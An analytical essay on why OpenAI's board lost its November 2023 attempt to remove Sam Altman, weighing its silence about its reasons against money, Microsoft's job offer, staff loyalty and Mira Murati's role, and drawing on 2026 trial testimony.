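A second motive, according to Hagey's reporting, was to protect Murati. The directors felt they could not reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her, and they were counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Sutskever's testimony about the screenshots supports the claim that some of the evidence came from her. Bloomberg's sources add that employees who complained to the directors about Altman did so warily because they feared what would happen if he found out.

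The obvious flaw in this, as Mowshowitz noted, is that protecting Murati was no reason to keep the case from her, as the directors did until later that weekend. Another flaw, at least as serious, is that much of the case did not depend on her. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. Toner had found out about the safety approvals herself, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner. They could have published all of that without exposing any employee.

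The directors may have been following legal advice. The Star-Advertiser reported that OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said publicly about the removal, and that the directors cited legal reasons when they refused to elaborate to the executives. The reporting does not explain the legal concern, but it may have been that a specific accusation of lying could lead to a lawsuit. The directors were also under pressure. In her first interview after the firing, Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023).

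Advice to say little in public does not explain why D'Angelo gave Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only generalities, since a director could still have briefed him in confidence. If the directors were trying to avoid legal trouble, it is also strange that they told the executives Altman had lied but said they could not explain how.

The directors may also not have expected to need a fuller explanation. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the directors had not anticipated that the firing would destabilise the company, and one of Bloomberg's sources said they had not expected the staff to rally to Altman so quickly. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. This explains the board's two sentences on Friday better than any of the grander motives. By Friday evening, though, the directors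 had met a room full of furious executives and could no longer have believed that nobody would object.

From Saturday, the board and Altman were negotiating. Bloomberg's anonymous sources describe the two sides bargaining in private over what to say publicly and when. The directors refused to issue the statement Altman wanted absolving him of wrongdoing. It is fair to infer that they also hesitated to publish accusations against a man they might be about to reinstate.

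Altman reportedly offered to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views, which would have supplied some of the evidence that the board had been unable or unwilling to produce for its charge. According to one source, the directors worried that an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for the firing, when they thought the problems went deeper. In another call that the New Yorker describes, they pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." (Altman said he did not recall the exchange.) The directors seem to have wanted him to admit to the whole pattern, but they got no public admission.

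The underlying difficulty was that the board's case rested on many incidents taken together. At the trial, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" that she said had "no one single cause". Farrow and Marantz went through the memos that Sutskever and Amodei compiled and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They found no single decisive piece of evidence, and thought that each incident might seem minor by itself. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could explain away any one incident, but that the accumulation had destroyed the directors' trust.

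A case like this is hard to explain to outsiders. The directors had experienced the incidents one at a time, in some cases over years, and each one had affected how they interpreted the next. An employee would hear them all at once and judge the rest by the silliest. Something like that happened on the Sunday, when the staff heard about two people with the same project. The idea that the directors foresaw this and kept quiet because of it is an inference, but their reported reaction to the apology shows that they were thinking along these lines.

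Even so, because their case rested on a pattern, the directors had reason to publish a list of incidents, and they had material for one. One incident was also serious enough on its own. If Altman did invent McCauley's opinion to push another director off the board, most people would see why the board could no longer trust him. McCauley could say whether he had, and she was one of the four people who had voted to fire him.

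## Would a fuller explanation have changed the outcome?

The best evidence that a fuller explanation might have helped is that several people whose support the board needed asked it for reasons and were dissatisfied with what they got. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, testified in a video shown at the Musk trial in May 2026 that she had pressed the directors for a fuller account of why they fired Altman (Bensinger and Babu, Reuters). She also said that the board "wasn't transparent" and had not followed a process people could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial).

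The board had appointed Emmett Shear to replace Murati, yet within days he was reportedly threatening to leave unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing (Horetski, *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*). He had not been able to get their detailed reasoning in writing. Shear had said publicly that he checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, so he had evidently heard something and now wanted proof. Presumably the directors had not shown him Sutskever's 52-page memo. Altman's return ended Shear's tenure after about 72 hours, and Shear said he was "deeply pleased" with the result (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*).

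Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that the phrase "not consistently candid" "just didn't sort of suffice". He thought the directors could have told him which incidents they meant, since Microsoft was a large investor and close partner, according to the CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. They did not, and he called their handling of the matter "amateur city".

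Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested to Nadella that the announcement had been a "pretty definitive statement" of why the board fired Altman. Lopatto disagreed in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, recalling that people had wondered at the time whether Altman had committed a crime. Sutskever testified the same day that the board had chosen the words carefully. Altman got no more explanation than Nadella did. According to Lopatto and Field, he testified that the directors would not explain why they thought he lacked candour, and that he warned them their blog post would cause chaos.

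In November 2023 the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the affair that the board could not fire Altman. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied that nobody had tested the staff with good arguments. His logic is right, because one failed attempt to fire Altman without giving particulars doesn't show what would happen if a board gave them. But it's no evidence that good arguments would have worked, either. A weaker version of Ord's conclusion also holds, since the board could fire Altman only if enough of the staff would put up with it.

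### Money and Microsoft

The staff had other reasons to want Altman back, and each might have mattered even if the board had published its case on Friday.

Money was one factor, because the firing put at risk a planned tender offer, a sale of employees' shares to investors, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. While Microsoft was discussing hiring the team, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The text exchange was unsealed before the Musk trial, according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Divided equally among 770 people, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each, though the real distribution was surely very unequal.

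A list of Altman's deceptions would not have saved the share sale. An employee who signed the letter mainly to protect the sale would probably have signed anyway, unless the investors had accepted the change of chief executive. But money is a better explanation for why people wanted the crisis to end than for why they wanted Altman. If Murati had taken charge with Microsoft's support, the same employee might have had good reason to keep quiet. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $4 billion, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

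Microsoft's offer to hire everyone probably mattered more, because staff could leave OpenAI and still have jobs with their colleagues. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported that the employee letter cited Microsoft's assurances. Nadella testified that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

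Nadella would have had that motive whatever the board said about Altman. Lopatto reported that Nadella had called Brockman to ask if something terrible had happened, and Brockman said no. D'Angelo had given Nadella much the same answer, and an honest list of incidents would not have changed that answer. The list would also have included Microsoft's test of a model in India before the required safety review, so publishing everything would have embarrassed the company whose support the board most needed.

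An explanation might have had more effect on how many employees would accept Microsoft's offer. Some might have hesitated to follow Altman if the board had accused him, with dates and documents, of deceiving his colleagues. Nobody knows how many, but even if a third of the staff had backed out, about 500 people would still have been threatening to leave, enough to cripple the company.

### Loyalty, fear and a shortage of allies

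Altman was popular, and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for his return, many of them posting that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Toner gave a less flattering explanation in her May 2024 podcast interview. She said the staff had been led to believe that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. By her account, some wanted the money from the tender offer, and others loved their teams or their work. She also said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner is not neutral, but Murati's complaint that Altman brought the head of human resources to their meetings fits her account.

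Some employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman and others out of fear of him. A detailed explanation might have shaken the loyal employees' confidence in him. The frightened ones already had doubts and needed to know that he was not coming back, which the directors couldn't promise because by Saturday morning they were talking to him about returning. Among those employees, the negotiations probably did the board more damage than the lack of published reasons.

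Sutskever had written much of the case for firing Altman himself, so he did not change sides because he lacked an explanation. When a lawyer asked why he had withdrawn his support for the firing, he replied, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." A public statement could have kept his support only by calming the colleagues he feared would leave.

With Altman and Brockman off the board, the three independent directors could still outvote Ilya Sutskever three to one after he signed the employee letter. But he was the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, so his signature left three outsiders in a fight with the company's staff.

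Those outsiders had prepared badly. Field and Lopatto reported that, according to Toner's testimony, they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, and had not pulled their personnel files or sought input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. During the crisis the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". If they had published their reasons on Friday and changed nothing else, they would still have had no ally at Microsoft and no executive willing to speak for them.

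The board's case may also have been too weak to persuade most employees, even if told in full. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision, from the unannounced release of ChatGPT to Altman allegedly making up her opinion of Toner. Employees had worked on the ChatGPT release themselves and were unlikely to see it as a scandal. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who thought the board owed everyone an explanation, still sided with Altman two years later.

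The directors could have made a stronger case by focusing on Altman's attempts to influence who supervised him. Toner's deposition, which Heath quotes, includes two examples besides the McCauley incident. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo leave over a conflict of interest, although Toner said D'Angelo's situation did not meet the directors' agreed standard for a conflict. Altman also proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

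Staff would have found this easier to follow than a complaint that Altman had given two people the same project. But many might have been happy to let a successful chief executive choose his own directors.

### Murati's part

Murati's position is the strongest evidence against the view that the board lost because it did not explain itself. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she still wanted him back. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about his management, which she apparently shared with him, saying that "constant panic" created "chaos and churn". She testified in 2026 that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was sometimes deceptive. But Field quotes her calling her concerns "completely management related", and she said she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive.

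Murati began working to bring Altman back almost as soon as the board replaced him with her. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reports that by Sunday she was planning to rehire him and Brockman. That night, after the directors had explained their reasons to her, she confirmed in texts with Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him.

When Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". She then asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Hassabis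 of Google DeepMind and Musk).

The staff may have been uninformed, but their most senior colleague was not, and these messages show her and Altman discussing when to send the letter. That makes it hard to see the letter as simply a revolt by people who had heard nothing.

Toner's testimony about Murati was harsh. She said Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and had not seen that she herself had "a pivotal role to play" in legitimizing it. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also called Murati "remarkably passive" and said she had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them.

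Murati believes she was rescuing OpenAI. In court she said that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, published as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she stood by the feedback she had given the board but said she had acted to save the mission and the team once she realised that the decision might be catastrophic. Asked what would have happened otherwise, she said OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded. She regretted not pausing longer over the transition plan. She said that there wasn't one, and that nobody had put much thought into transparency or bringing the team along.

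Murati's position is consistent, because someone can think that a chief executive is a deceptive manager and also that firing him overnight will wreck the company. Sutskever and Nadella feared a collapse too. But the danger was that the staff would leave, and Murati made this more likely by putting her name at the top of the letter in which they threatened to. Her prediction that OpenAI would have imploded is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if she had defended the board.

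The directors' own conduct weakens Toner's complaint. They had hidden Murati's role partly to protect her, and they gave her Altman's job without first explaining why they had fired him. They could hardly expect her to tell the company that afternoon that she had supplied evidence against him. By Sunday night, though, she knew their reasons and had less excuse for letting her colleagues believe there was little behind the charge.

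The board owed the employees and the public an explanation. But an explanation from Murati to her colleagues would have had the best chance of working, because they trusted her and could not dismiss her as an outsider who didn't understand how the company worked. It was still the board's job to find out, before announcing anything, whether she would give one.

### Suppose the board had briefed the executives first

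If the directors had shown Murati and the other executives their evidence on Thursday evening, after voting but before announcing the decision, roughly the following would still have had to happen for Altman to stay out.

1. The board has documents to show. This is documented. It had Sutskever's memo and the screenshots, and Toner and McCauley could describe some incidents from their own knowledge.
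2. Altman does not find out in time to stop it. This is plausible. The directors did tell Murati on Thursday night that they were removing him, and he was still surprised on Friday. Telling several more executives would have been riskier, but once four directors had signed the decision, he had no vote with which to block it.
3. The executives take the evidence seriously. This is plausible, at least for part of it. Jason Kwon, who accused the directors on Friday of violating their duties, was the lawyer whose opinion on GPT-4 Turbo Altman had allegedly misreported. He could have confirmed that item on the spot. Lightcap could have checked the second-hand story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, and might have knocked it down.
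4. Murati agrees to defend the decision to the staff. This is guesswork, and the evidence leans against it. She wanted a fuller explanation, but when she got one she went on working for Altman's return. Hearing it before the panic began might have made a difference.
5. Microsoft waits before offering everyone a job. This is also guesswork. Nadella wanted a call in advance and some details, and might have been calmer if Murati had vouched for the board. He would still have worried about Altman and Brockman starting a rival.
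6. Most of the staff stay. This is guesswork too. A letter without Murati's name would have had less authority, but no evidence shows how many of the others would have signed it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three steps had an even chance of success if the earlier steps had succeeded. The plan would then have had a one in eight chance of working. The odds would be much higher if Murati's support would have settled the matter with Microsoft and the staff, and lower if she meant it when she said she wanted Altman to stay. Most of the disagreement about the silence view is about these odds.

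The briefing would have been worth holding even if Murati had refused. The directors would have learned on Thursday night, while they could still delay the announcement, that they had no successor. They could not have delayed it for long, because too many people would have known.

### Altman keeps his job

Altman was still chief executive during the May 2026 trial and was back on the eight-member board, according to Courthouse News. By then Toner had given her examples publicly, Sutskever's memo had come out and Murati had challenged his honesty in testimony. If the board's reasons were strong enough to have won the fight in 2023, one might expect them to have led to his removal later.

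The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Musk's lawyers had used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described. On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to reach its unanimous decision, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

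Altman kept his job after the reasons came out, which is some evidence that they were not overwhelming. But it's weak evidence of what effect they would have had in November 2023, because much else had changed. Of the four directors who had voted to fire him, only D'Angelo was still on the board. Sutskever and Murati, the two employees best placed to explain the charges, had left the company. The details also came out over two years, by which time the incidents were old and OpenAI was far more valuable.

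The decision was also different. In November 2023 the board had already removed Altman, and the staff had to decide whether to fight for his return. After he returned, removing him would have required a new board to fire him again, or employees to revolt with no vacancy to fill and no offer from Microsoft. Employees do still have some power, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a case in which they used it. Their failure to move against Altman is therefore some evidence, but not proof, of how they would have reacted to the same information on the afternoon he was fired.
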